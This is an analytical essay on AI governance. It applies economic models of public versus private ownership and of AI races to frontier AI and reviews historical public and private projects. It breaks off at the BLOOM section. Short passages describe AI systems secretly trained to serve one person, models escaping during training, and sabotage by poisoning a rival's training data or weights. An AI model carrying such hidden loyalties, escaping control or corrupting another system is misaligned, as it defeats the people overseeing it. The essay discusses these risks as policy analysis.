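Suppose cost-cutting saves $20√e million and each dollar saved causes 80 cents of damage. Suppose also that improvements are worth $20√i million and that λ is 0.8.

The private owner sets 10/√e = 1, so e is 100. This saves 200, causes 160 of damage and takes 100 of effort, for a net loss of 60. For quality, the owner sets ½ × 10/√i = 1, so i is 25. The improvements are worth 100 and take 25 of effort, for a gain of 75. Private ownership therefore produces a net gain of 75 − 60 = 15.

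The public manager sets 0.4 × (10 − 8)/√e = 1, so e is only 0.64. This saves 16, does 12.8 of damage and takes 0.64 of effort, for a gain of about 2.6. For quality, the manager sets 0.4 × 10/√i = 1, so i is 16. The improvements are worth 80 and take 16 of effort, for a gain of 64. Public ownership therefore produces about 67 in total, far more than private ownership but well below the best possible result of 104.

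To find out when public ownership wins, let *k* be the damage from each dollar saved. The same steps give these totals:

Private: 175 − 200k

Public: 100 × (λ − λ²/4) × [1 + (1 − k)²]

With λ at 0.8, the public total is larger when k is above about 0.46, so public ownership wins if each dollar saved does more than 46 cents of damage. If public managers are impossible to replace (λ = 1), the threshold falls to 33 cents. If they have weak incentives (λ = 0.4), it rises to 68 cents. The value of improvements matters too, as the third case here shows:

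| Case, with λ = 0.8 | Best possible | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cents of damage per dollar saved | 104 | 15 | 67 |
| 20 cents of damage per dollar saved | 164 | 135 | 105 |
| 80 cents of damage, improvements three times as valuable | 904 | 615 | 579 |

Hart and colleagues prove the general pattern without choosing particular numbers. Public ownership is better if the damage from cost-cutting almost cancels the savings and either improvements matter little or public managers are nearly irreplaceable. Private ownership is better if cost-cutting does little damage, or if there are few costs to cut and public managers have weak incentives.

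The model leaves out cost cuts that do more harm than the money they save is worth, which are the cuts people fear most in AI. Including them would strengthen the case for public ownership, because a public manager would gain nothing by looking for such a cut, while a private owner could make it or demand money for not making it.

### Safety as the missing quality

A contract for an AI model can specify how quickly it must answer and how many coding problems it must solve, but not every way it might do harm. An AI company could therefore reduce safety without breaking the contract, just as a prison contractor can reduce the quality of its guards. For example, the company could test a model for one week instead of four, or move chips from safety research to a new product.

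AI differs from prisons because the government is not the only buyer. Hart and colleagues show that private owners have ideal incentives if suppliers compete and customers can judge quality. The AI market roughly meets these conditions for usefulness. When judging safety, customers are more like hospital patients, who often cannot tell whether the hospital has cut costs on their care. AI customers also have little reason to pay to protect strangers.

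The model may therefore overstate the benefits of private ownership. Its private owner receives half the value of every improvement because the government pays for it, whereas an AI company might recover only a tenth of the value of a safety improvement. In the case with 20 cents of damage, this would reduce the private total from 135 to 79, below the public total of 105. Besides preventing companies from cutting corners, somebody would have to pay them for safety research, as Harris and Harris want the government to do.

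The model may also be too favourable to the state, because it first assumes an official who cares about all the damage. An official who wants a new weapon before the next election may ignore b(e) just as a company would. Hart and colleagues also consider dishonest politicians. Corrupt politicians privatise too much, because a contractor with a secure deal can afford a larger bribe than an employee who might be dismissed. Politicians who want to reward supporters with jobs keep too much in public hands.

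If AI automated research and supplied the ideas, the government would depend less on any particular manager. This would lower λ, giving public managers even less reason to make an effort. But their effort would also matter less, so the overall effect is uncertain.

*Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership*, a later revision of the theory, instead attributes public managers' weak incentives to soft budgets, where an organisation in trouble can expect more money. Large AI companies may come to expect this too. Forever Wars reports that in November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer spoke of a government "backstop" for financing chips and other infrastructure. If investors believe that the government would rescue a company, private ownership imposes less discipline, and taxpayers bear the risk without any control.

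### Could the law make safety enforceable?

Hart and colleagues note that a regulation can be treated as another incomplete contract. A rule that prevents the most harmful shortcuts reduces the damage from cost-cutting, which can make private ownership better than public ownership. In the example, reducing the damage from 80 cents to 20 raises the private total from 15 to 135 but the public total only from 67 to 105, so better enforcement helps private ownership more.

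Prisons show how difficult it is to write standards that specify what an operator must do. The American Correctional Association had 463 standards for adult prisons, but they mostly required a prison to have written policies and usually did not specify their content. Trump's AI accord has the same weakness, since it does not specify how safe a model must be. One private prison in Tennessee, run by a well-regarded company, reported 214 injuries in 15 months, while two comparable state prisons reported 21 and 51, though the prisons may have counted injuries differently.

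Audits can show whether a company ran the tests it promised. But auditors need access, and someone has to act on their findings. At a private detention centre in New Jersey, the contractor broke its promises on training and told guards not to share information with the government officials on site. The immigration service did not do all it could to enforce the contract, and a riot broke out in June 1995. An AI auditor would also face the problem that a model can pass every known test and still do something nobody thought to test.

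Liability avoids part of this problem, because the law does not have to define safety in advance. A court can wait for the harm and make the company pay. If a company expects to pay a share *p* of the damage it causes, its condition for cost-cutting becomes:

c′(e) − p b′(e) = 1

With p at 1, the company makes exactly the cuts that are best for society, but private ownership can be better than public ownership even when p is lower. In the example with 80 cents of damage, it becomes better once the company expects to pay about 56% of the damage.

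Companies might well expect to pay the full cost of ordinary accidents, if victims can prove what caused them, but they could not pay the full cost of a catastrophe. A company worth $380 billion can cover at most 19% of a $2 trillion loss. Compulsory insurance would raise that share, but insurers have limited money too. Victims would find a federal laboratory harder to sue than a company, because the US government is immune from lawsuits except where Congress has allowed them. Public ownership would therefore weaken liability for ordinary accidents, where liability works best.

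### Weapons and armies

The same model implies that private companies should make weapons, because new designs are very valuable and a government can specify how a weapon must perform and test it before paying. It also implies that armies should be public, because nobody can write a contract that covers everything an army might have to do. A private army could demand more money in an emergency or threaten the country that hired it. A government can dismiss a general as soon as it suspects treason, but it might have to wait for a private army to break its contract, by which time it could be too late.

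A powerful AI model that translates documents or writes software is like a weapon, because the buyer can test the results and switch suppliers. A model that commands drones or runs a power grid is more like an army. The most defensible division is therefore for companies to build models and for the state to operate any that it gives such powers, using its own machines and staff.

This division does not cover a model that is dangerous before anyone uses it, for instance because it might escape during training. Safety then depends on the builder's caution, which is hard to specify in a contract. The case for public ownership of the laboratory is strongest here, but only if the officials in charge would be more careful than the company.

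## Would one national project be safer than several competing companies?

A laboratory that fears being overtaken has less time to be careful, whoever owns it. The safety of powerful AI may therefore depend on how many organisations are building it. A government could merge the leading American developers into one public project. It could also let one private company buy the others without enforcing antitrust law against it, as in one version of Bostrom's investment plan. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company would be better than several.

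Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with several competing ones on how hard developers would race, how much power would end up in a few hands, and how well developers could protect their models from theft. Forethought guesses that a merger would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. But it calls the note rough and the question very unclear, and thinks nobody should be very confident that a merger would be good.

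### How rivals trade safety for speed

The main argument for a merger is that competitors cut corners on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this mathematically as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so a team can win by being more capable or by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

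Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose that no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

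se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

With n teams and enmity e, the chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. When μ and e are both 1, the chance is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If enmity falls to 0.5, it is zero for two teams and 60% for five.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

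| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More information makes the race more dangerous. When all the competitors know each other's capabilities, the leader takes fewer precautions if the runner-up is close behind. AI companies publish test scores and sell their models to anyone, including each other, so the last column is probably closest to their situation.

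Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge would usually help. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

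The model explains well why decent people might skimp on safety, but it cannot show that a single project would be safe, because it assumes that a team taking every precaution never has an accident. Under that assumption, a team with no rivals would face no risk. A real project could try hard to be safe and still have an accident, with no competitor to point out its mistake.

Forethought adds that competition can improve safety. Companies examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to make safer products if customers can tell the difference, though often they can't. Teams inside a merged project might also race each other. But Bostrom points out that a company that declines to build a harmful product achieves little if a competitor builds it, which is a reason to want only one leading developer or very few.

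Regulation could remove much of the danger without a merger. If a law forced every team in the model to set s at 1, there would be no disasters, and the most capable team would still win. No team would fall behind by being careful, because its rivals would have to be equally careful. But an American law would not bind Chinese developers.

### A merger at home and a race abroad

A merger of American companies would not bind Chinese developers either, but it might put the United States further ahead of them. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling America's chips would be equivalent to about a year of normal growth in compute. Forethought explains that this could make AI safer because a country with a long lead can risk slowing down at the most dangerous stage, between AI that matches people and AI that far exceeds them.

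But China could respond by merging its own developers, and if it did so more efficiently than the United States, the American lead would shrink. A merged American project would probably also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. China might try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most of the best AI chips come from. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

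Even a long lead improves safety only if the leader is willing to slow down. A government that had merged its companies to beat China would find it hard to tell voters that the project was ahead and should now stop for six months. That seems a more serious problem than bureaucracy, because the chance to pause is the main safety benefit of being ahead.

The race model suggests that a merger could add very little safety if it replaced several commercial rivals with one more hostile national rival. Suppose a merger reduced five teams to two national projects but doubled the enmity between them from 0.5 to 1. If every team knew every team's capability, the chance of disaster would stay at 67%. If no team knew any team's capability, the chance would fall only from 60% to 50%, whereas without the extra enmity it would fall to zero. These numbers are only illustrative, and the model assumes that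 every team is equally hostile to every other.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between the United States and China. He argues that arms control between the two governments would give the companies less reason to behave ruthlessly. An arms control agreement is more promising than merging the companies because it could reduce both kinds of competition, though Ferguson sees little sign of one.

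### Would rivals sabotage the project?

China might attack a US national project as well as speed up its own work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would endanger China whether it succeeded or failed. If the United States controlled a superintelligence, it could dominate China, and if it lost control, everyone could die. They therefore expect China to try to disable the project before it is finished. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists.

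An attacker could begin by spying, and then have insiders or hackers quietly corrupt the training data or the weights, so that the finished model performed worse than its makers expected for no obvious reason. The precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If covert sabotage failed, the attacker could openly hack the cooling systems or nearby power stations. As a last resort, it could bomb the data centres or threaten something unrelated to AI.

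Hendrycks and colleagues think that a government could not protect its project from attack or sabotage. Nothing currently stops a hypersonic missile from hitting a data centre above ground. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build, cost several hundred billion dollars and be hard to cool or expand, and insiders could still sabotage it. Many of the researchers would also have to be Chinese citizens. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that if each side knows the other can stop it, neither will try to dominate. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to explain in advance how they would respond to a threatening project, allow inspections, and build data centres far from cities.

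The weak point in this argument is its comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually and much of the work happens on computers that also serve customers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that the standoff would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it. Its historical examples are the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear research and American cyberattacks on the nuclear programmes of Iran (with Israel) and North Korea. None of these targets was a superpower, and American and Chinese leaders would have to be much more careful about attacking each other's data centres.

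Deterrence could also become more dangerous over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that AI may make computer networks and buildings much harder to infiltrate. If quiet sabotage stopped working, each side could threaten the other only with missiles. A leader who thought a rival was close to superintelligence would then have to choose between starting a war and doing nothing.

Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe several corporate efforts to build superintelligence as "AI Manhattan Projects" already under way. China has mostly responded by competing with them. This could mean that the companies are not yet close enough to superintelligence to alarm China, or that the prediction is wrong. In either case, a powerful enough private model would presumably frighten China too. A merger would increase this existing risk of attack by adding an official aim, a military chain of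 command and a single obvious target.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that governments understand this and act to survive. If both assumptions hold, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence and might risk a limited war to stop it.

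If China could then steal the project's work, the United States would gain no lasting lead, and if it couldn't, it would have more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this dilemma, and none helps much. China might not understand what was at stake, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might hide its progress, but that is unlikely because the project would need so much construction and electricity. Or China might think it could win, but then the race would be so close that neither side would have time for safety.

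They conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, where each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, both countries get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their printed table swaps these last two numbers, but the text makes the meaning clear.) Let *p* be the chance that the other country holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better if

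10p > 1 + p, so p > 1/9

A country would need to be only about 11% sure of the other country's restraint, so inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that a country gains little by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9.5 instead of 2, the required confidence would be 67%. If it were worth more than 10, each country would want to race whatever the other did, as in the prisoner's dilemma. A government that was optimistic about controlling superintelligence might well value victory that highly. Katzke and Futerman give an example of their own in which a country concerned only with its survival would race. It thinks its own superintelligence would have a 10% chance of escaping control, but that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control of its own.

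Hendrycks and colleagues reject voluntary moratoriums because armed forces want the abilities a moratorium would forbid, such as hacking, and because neither side could check on the other. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about checking, since a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. But they concede that better algorithms could make such a project smaller and harder to find. This problem has become more serious since 2024, as Anthropic's relatively small training runs show.

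*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a formal model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Models like these show that a race is not inevitable, but they don't establish what the leaders of the United States and China believe about the payoffs. They also don't show that competing American companies would be safer than a merged project, because China might fear either. If superintelligence would bring only a gradual advantage, China would have less reason to attack, but the United States would also have less reason to merge its companies.

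Bostrom proposes another way to calm rivals: letting them buy shares in the leading company. A government that owned shares would have something to lose by attacking the company. That might reassure smaller countries more than it would reassure China, which could own 20% of an American company and still be unable to stop the US government from using the company's models for war.

### Stealing the weights

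A merged project would have the best protection that American intelligence agencies could give it, and more money for security than any one company. It would also have fewer systems to protect. With several companies, a thief can choose the one with the worst security.

If each of five companies independently had a 10% chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A single project would be less likely to suffer a theft than the five companies together, even if its risk were three or four times that of a typical company. But a thief who stole the project's weights would get the combined work of all five.

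Some security weaknesses grow with a project's size, because a larger project has more staff and buildings to protect. Merging the companies would also do little to secure the hardware. Harris and Harris, who favour a national project, report that American data centres rely on Chinese factories for important components, many of which an adversary could tamper with. The merged project would still have to buy those parts or wait for new suppliers.

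The Manhattan Project shows how badly a state can fail to protect its secrets. It had guarded sites, censored mail and a rule that people should know only what their jobs required, but the Soviet Union still had several sources at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. So did Theodore Hall, an American physicist who was 19 when he approached the Soviets. Neither knew the other was spying, so Moscow could check one account against the other. The first Soviet bomb, which exploded in August 1949, was a close copy of the American design.

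Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who passed Manhattan Project secrets to the Soviet Union, acted largely from political conviction, and physical security does little to stop people with that motive. A national AI project would have the same problem if some of its staff came to believe that one country should not control superintelligence. A single theft would also do more damage. The Soviet Union still needed four years to make plutonium and build a bomb from what it had learned, whereas a country with enough chips could run stolen model weights almost at once.

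Forethought argues that merging the companies into one project would make model weights harder to steal, which would stop criminals and weaker states. But China has some of the world's best spies, and a merger would give it a stronger motive to use them, perhaps earlier. A single project would therefore probably do more to keep dangerous models away from terrorists than to preserve an American lead over China.

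The government could offer much of the same protection to several companies, or require them to meet the same standard. Companies would have a strong incentive to comply if they could not sell their models otherwise. Forethought sees no reason in principle why this would fail, but says it has no special expertise in security. If only one site could be made safe from a determined state, that would be one of the best arguments for a merger.

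### Who could stop a single project?

Anyone who wants to seize a country by force has always needed many helpers who could refuse, such as soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to keep the government running. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could do these people's work and so remove this obstacle. They describe three dangers. Leaders could openly build AI systems that are loyal only to them. Someone could secretly train a model to serve a particular person while it appeared to serve everyone. A small group could keep exclusive control of the best AI for planning, hacking and designing weapons.

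A merger would make the last two dangers worse. Forethought explains that companies competing for customers have to sell their best models, which gives other people nearly the same abilities as the companies themselves. A project without competitors could keep its best model to itself. Competitors also employ many of the people who have the skill to discover a secret loyalty and a reason to expose it. Forethought also published *AI-Enabled Coups*, so the two works are not independent, but that doesn't affect whether the reasoning is sound.

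A single project would also be closer to the government, because a president could monitor one AI project closely but could hardly do the same for five. Together, the president and the project's director might have both the legal authority and the technical means to ignore everyone else. Katzke and Futerman think this could destroy the liberal democracy that an American project was supposed to defend.

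But having several companies would not necessarily spread power widely. If one company automated its research first, it could pull far ahead of the others, and its chief executive might become as powerful as the director of a national project. Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best. The leader could also be required to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of its best model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). These rules would limit how far ahead any company could get, but only if the government enforced them against the most powerful company in the world.

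Courts and Congress could still check a merged project, but they can act only on what they know. Bostrom notes that even Harry Truman, as vice president, did not learn of the Manhattan Project until Roosevelt died. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) therefore proposes a board of technical experts with legal power from Congress to forbid the project from training a new model or expanding what a system is allowed to do. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage, so that the people running the project would not be assessing the risks of their own work.

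Such a board would be much better than nothing, and it could stop a reckless director early on. It would be less useful against a director who already had a superintelligent model and the president's support. Forethought finds no convincing explanation in existing plans of what would stop such a project from ignoring its checks.

Other checks would become much weaker:

- Researchers could still resign in protest, but they could no longer join another frontier developer or found one.
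- Customers could not switch to another model.
- A company could not refuse a government order and survive on private business, as Anthropic did in 2026.

The same dispute showed that competition is a limited check on the government, because the Defense Department could turn to OpenAI when another company refused. If there had been only one private developer, its refusal could have left the armed forces without a frontier model, giving one chief executive a great deal of power. A state-run project would have had no separate company that could refuse.

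A national project could keep some competition by doing only the initial training and safety tests, then letting private companies adapt and sell the models. The law could also bar the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But the government could cancel these arrangements whenever it liked. Independent competitors are harder to get rid of because they have their own money, staff and customers.

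Developers could also train the model to refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers should. That could work in a company or a national project, but someone independent would have to confirm that the training had no secret exceptions. If the companies merged into one national project, most of the people able to check this would work for the project.

### How sure is Forethought?

Forethought's strongest argument against a merger is the one about concentrated power, because it doesn't depend on guessing how China would react. Its assumption that regulation would keep several companies reasonably safe is weaker. Forethought says it would have to change its mind if regulation failed, if only a single project could be made secure, or if China lacked the chips to speed up. It also puts the chance of catastrophe from AI that developers can't control below 10%, which it says is lower than many estimates.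 Someone who thought this chance was 50% might reasonably accept a greater risk of dictatorship to slow the race.

Supporters of a merger sometimes argue that it will happen anyway, so people should design it well. Rising costs could reduce the number of developers, but if selling AGI brought in more than twice what it cost to train, two companies could share the market and both make money. Antitrust law also works against a monopoly.

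Forethought thinks that how well either arrangement is designed matters more than the number of projects. Several companies that need strict approval for each large training run could be safer than a secret national project, while a well-designed national project could be safer than an unregulated race between companies. Both of the safer versions need a competent government, so a country that could not regulate five companies might not be able to run one project well either.

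### Slowing down with more developers

*AI 2040*, a plan published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, does not rely on merging developers. In the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to delay superintelligence until 2040. Dozens of companies around the world are allowed to catch up with the leaders, and both countries accept "mutually assured compute destruction", a threat to computing power that resembles MAIM.

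The deal would ban the very rapid progress that could follow if AI took over AI research. Data centres that train frontier models would have to publish their methods, while those serving customers could stay private, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" (*First look*). Outsiders could then check the companies' work, and spies would have much less to steal.

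With 24 teams that all know each other's capabilities, and with μ and e set to 1, the race model's formula gives a 96% chance of disaster. But the model lets each team choose how much safety to give up for speed, and the agreement is meant to take away that choice. The plan therefore depends almost entirely on inspectors detecting cheating and governments being willing to act. A country or company that secretly broke the agreement would be able to use everyone else's published methods.

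If the deal held, it would address both racing and the concentration of power, whereas a merger would probably reduce one and worsen the other. But a deal reached in 2029 could be too late, because the AI Futures Project expects companies to build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years.

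## How have public and private projects performed?

The arguments about ownership and mergers rest largely on models and forecasts, but past projects provide some measured results. A public project and a company both sequenced the human genome. NASA has bought rockets under two very different kinds of contract. Japan and the United States ran large state AI programmes in the 1980s, and several governments now fund language models that anyone can test against private ones.

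### Two teams, one genome

The Human Genome Project, a mostly government-funded effort, began in 1990 and aimed to read all human DNA by 2005. In May 1998 a new company, Celera, promised to do it in three years. The public project then brought its deadline forward to 2003 and promised a rough draft sooner. Both teams published drafts in February 2001. Celera stopped at its draft, and the public project finished in April 2003.

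The public Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion and Celera's sequence about $300 million, but this difference is weak evidence that private firms are more efficient. The $3 billion paid for more than a decade of work, including research on other species and on sequencing methods. Celera started later, had faster machines and used data that the public project had already published. Competition from Celera also seems to have sped up the public project, so each team affected what the other spent and achieved.

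It is easier to compare how the teams shared their results. Public laboratories had to post each sequence online within 24 hours. Celera let academics use its data for non-commercial research, but drug companies paid it $5 million to $15 million a year, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on one of its genes had to negotiate a licence. Celera lost this control over a gene once the public project had sequenced it too, and everyone knew that would happen by 2003.

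In *Intellectual property rights and innovation* (2012), the economist Heidi Williams used these temporary rights to estimate how private control affects later research. Celera had held rights to 1,682 of the 27,882 known genes. Between 2001 and 2009, scientists published an average of 1.2 papers on what each Celera gene does, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. By 2009, laboratories offered diagnostic tests using 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

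Part of this difference has nothing to do with Celera's rights. The public project had deliberately started with genes of known medical value, so Celera's were less promising on average. When Williams adjusted for the number of papers on each gene before 2001, the gap shrank. Williams therefore also compared each gene with itself, before and after Celera lost control of it:

papers on gene g in year y = a(g) + b(y) + β × C

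Here a(g) stands for how interesting the gene is, and b(y) for anything that affected all genes that year, such as research budgets. C is 1 while only Celera has the gene and 0 afterwards. Williams estimated β at −0.11, so each gene lost about one paper for every nine years under Celera's control. That is a large effect, because the average gene attracted only about one paper every four years.

A further test used only Celera's genes. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier research on a gene did not predict the year it was sequenced. Scientists were soon publishing as much each year on the later group as on the earlier one, but their knowledge of what the later group's genes do was still about a year behind in 2008. From all the tests together, Williams estimates a 20 to 30 percent loss of later research and products.

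Celera would have gained from licensing its genes widely, yet its rights held back a lot of work. Williams suggests that bargaining broke down because Celera could not know what a new test would cost to develop, and because a company that had already developed one was in a weak position to negotiate the licence.

AI companies avoid some of this trouble by selling access to their models at posted prices. A start-up can build a product on Claude or GPT without negotiating. The genome result applies better to work that needs a model's weights or training data, which outsiders often cannot get at any price. Research on why a model fails is one example.

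The study is also better evidence about the effects of sharing than about the effects of public ownership. The public genes attracted more research because the laboratories had to publish the sequences within a day. A classified national AI project would share even less than Celera did, and it might have good reason to, because the weights of a model that can design weapons are much more dangerous than a gene sequence.

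Williams does not judge whether Celera did more harm than good, since its entry may have led to the whole genome being sequenced sooner. A government could have kept any gain in speed and still made the data public by buying out Celera's rights. Governments could also buy out the rights to AI models and publish them, if the models are useful to researchers but no longer dangerous or very profitable.

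### What Falcon 9 would have cost NASA

In 2006 NASA began paying companies to develop rockets and capsules that could carry cargo to the International Space Station. It paid them fixed sums for reaching agreed milestones, and they had to invest their own money too. One of the companies, SpaceX, first flew its Falcon 9 rocket in June 2010.

NASA then estimated what Falcon 9 would have cost under its usual "cost-plus" contracts, in which the government repays a contractor's costs and adds a fee. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) contain two rounds of results, in 2010 dollars:

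| Estimate | Traditional approach | Commercial approach |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2010 | $3.98 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Revised, after a visit to SpaceX | $1.38 billion | $443 million |

SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, put the actual cost of developing the Falcon 9 rocket at just over $300 million in *Statement on Launch Costs from SpaceX CEO Elon Musk*. SpaceX had also spent about $90 million on Falcon 1, a smaller rocket whose technology it reused. NASA verified both figures.

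The first estimate therefore implies that SpaceX did the job for a tenth of the traditional cost, and the revised one a little over a quarter. NASA changed its estimate so much because its staff learned that SpaceX had reused more existing hardware than they had assumed, and because they corrected errors in the weights they had entered.

Even the revised comparison exaggerates the effect of the contract. The traditional figure includes $483 million for the contractor's fee, programme support and unexpected costs, and the commercial figure includes nothing for these. Without them, the traditional rocket would cost $900 million, about twice as much as the commercial one. The rest of the gap comes from settings that NASA's staff chose in the model. They set the fixed-price project to have stable requirements, an efficient team, lean management and no government oversight, and the cost-plus project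 to have the opposite. The model's database contained no commercial projects, according to NASA, so the staff could not use it to check those settings.

SpaceX undoubtedly built a good rocket cheaply. The reason for the low cost is less certain, because NASA did not analyze the cost difference in detail. SpaceX credited its small workforce, modest facilities and habit of making parts itself. It estimated that every dollar of work sent to a subcontractor cost $3 to $5 because of overheads and profit.

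### The Space Launch System

The Space Launch System (SLS), NASA's own Moon rocket, is the usual contrast. Congress ordered it in 2010 and wanted it ready by the end of 2016, but it first flew in November 2022. That year, NASA's inspector general estimated that each of the first four rockets would cost $2.2 billion to produce, and that each launch would cost $4.1 billion with the crew capsule and ground systems included. Neither figure includes development costs.

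*The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost* (Jones, 2018) gives Falcon 9's advertised price as $62 million for up to 22,800 kilograms in low orbit, or $2,720 per kilogram. The Space Shuttle cost $54,500 per kilogram, 20 times as much. SLS can lift about 95,000 kilograms, so at $2.2 billion per launch it costs roughly $23,000 per kilogram. These comparisons are a little unfair to NASA. Falcon 9 can lift its maximum load only if SpaceX discards the booster, which costs extra, and NASA designed SLS to send people to the Moon, not satellites into low orbit.

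Boeing and Northrop Grumman built the main parts of SLS under cost-plus contracts, so the government did not build that rocket itself, either. NASA also set the goal that Falcon 9 served, and Zapata's *The Opportunity in Commercial Approaches for Future NASA Deep Space Exploration Elements* notes that NASA put a few hundred million dollars into the rocket's development. Both rockets are therefore public programmes that relied on private firms, and they differ mainly in the type of contract. SLS had no customers besides NASA, and Congress had told the agency to reuse Shuttle parts and contracts where it could. SpaceX could choose its own design and sell the same rocket to satellite companies.

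A fixed price does not guarantee success. In 2014 NASA gave Boeing and SpaceX fixed-price contracts to carry astronauts. SpaceX flew its first crew in 2020. Boeing did so only in 2024, and NASA brought the capsule home empty because it did not trust the thrusters. Boeing has lost more than $2 billion on the contract. The fixed price protected taxpayers from most of the overrun but did not prevent the delay.

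An AI agency could copy the cargo programme if it knew what it wanted, such as a model that translates classified documents with a given accuracy. Superintelligence has no agreed test, so the government would have to keep changing the milestones, and a fixed price would be much less useful.

### Two AI programmes from the 1980s

Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 as a ten-year plan to develop computers that would reason by applying logical rules, with many processors working at once. A central institute ran the work with researchers on loan from companies such as Fujitsu and Hitachi. The government spent more than $400 million. The project produced working parallel computers and a programming language for them, but hardly any products that companies wanted. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

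The project alarmed other governments. Britain began the Alvey Programme, and in 1983 the US military's research agency, DARPA, began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent $1 billion over ten years. DARPA wanted to develop better chips, use them to run more intelligent software, and put that software into three military systems: a driverless vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a planner for naval battles. By 1987 the vehicle could follow a road at about 20 kilometres an hour but was far from ready for a battlefield. DARPA shifted its money towards fast parallel computers, where the programme had more success.

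One explanation for the failures is that officials chose the wrong technology. Both programmes relied heavily on software that followed rules written by experts, which worked poorly outside narrow tasks. Japan also designed special hardware just as ordinary microprocessors were becoming fast and cheap. This fits the complaint that governments are bad at choosing which technologies to back.

But private investors made the same bet. American start-ups sold rule-based "expert systems" and special computers to run them, and the market for those computers collapsed in 1987. Since private companies failed too, state control is unlikely to be the main reason. A better explanation is that nobody could yet build the kind of machine intelligence they wanted. Neural networks, the technology behind today's models, needed far more computing power and data than anyone had in the 1980s, so even a better-managed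 programme would probably have failed.

Management still made some difference. The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman found that DARPA never connected Strategic Computing's work on chips, software and vehicles, and that successive managers changed the priorities. People who worked on the Fifth Generation say in its defence that they were doing basic research, and that foreign writers invented the promise of machines that would dominate the world's computer industry. This is partly fair, although the ministry had encouraged high hopes when it wanted money.

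The programmes also reacted differently to bad news. The Japanese institute stuck with logic programming until the end. DARPA cut its spending on expert systems in the late 1980s, when a new head of its computing office decided that they were leading nowhere. Private firms went bankrupt. Since AI developers now have a method that works, the old failures are weak evidence that a state programme would fail today, but they suggest that such a programme would need someone with the power to abandon its main method if a better one appeared elsewhere.

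### Publicly built language models

Language models allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can run the same tests on all of them. In 2022, an international group of researchers trained BLOOM, an early public model, on a French state supercomputer. It was about as large as OpenAI's GPT-3, which was already two years old.

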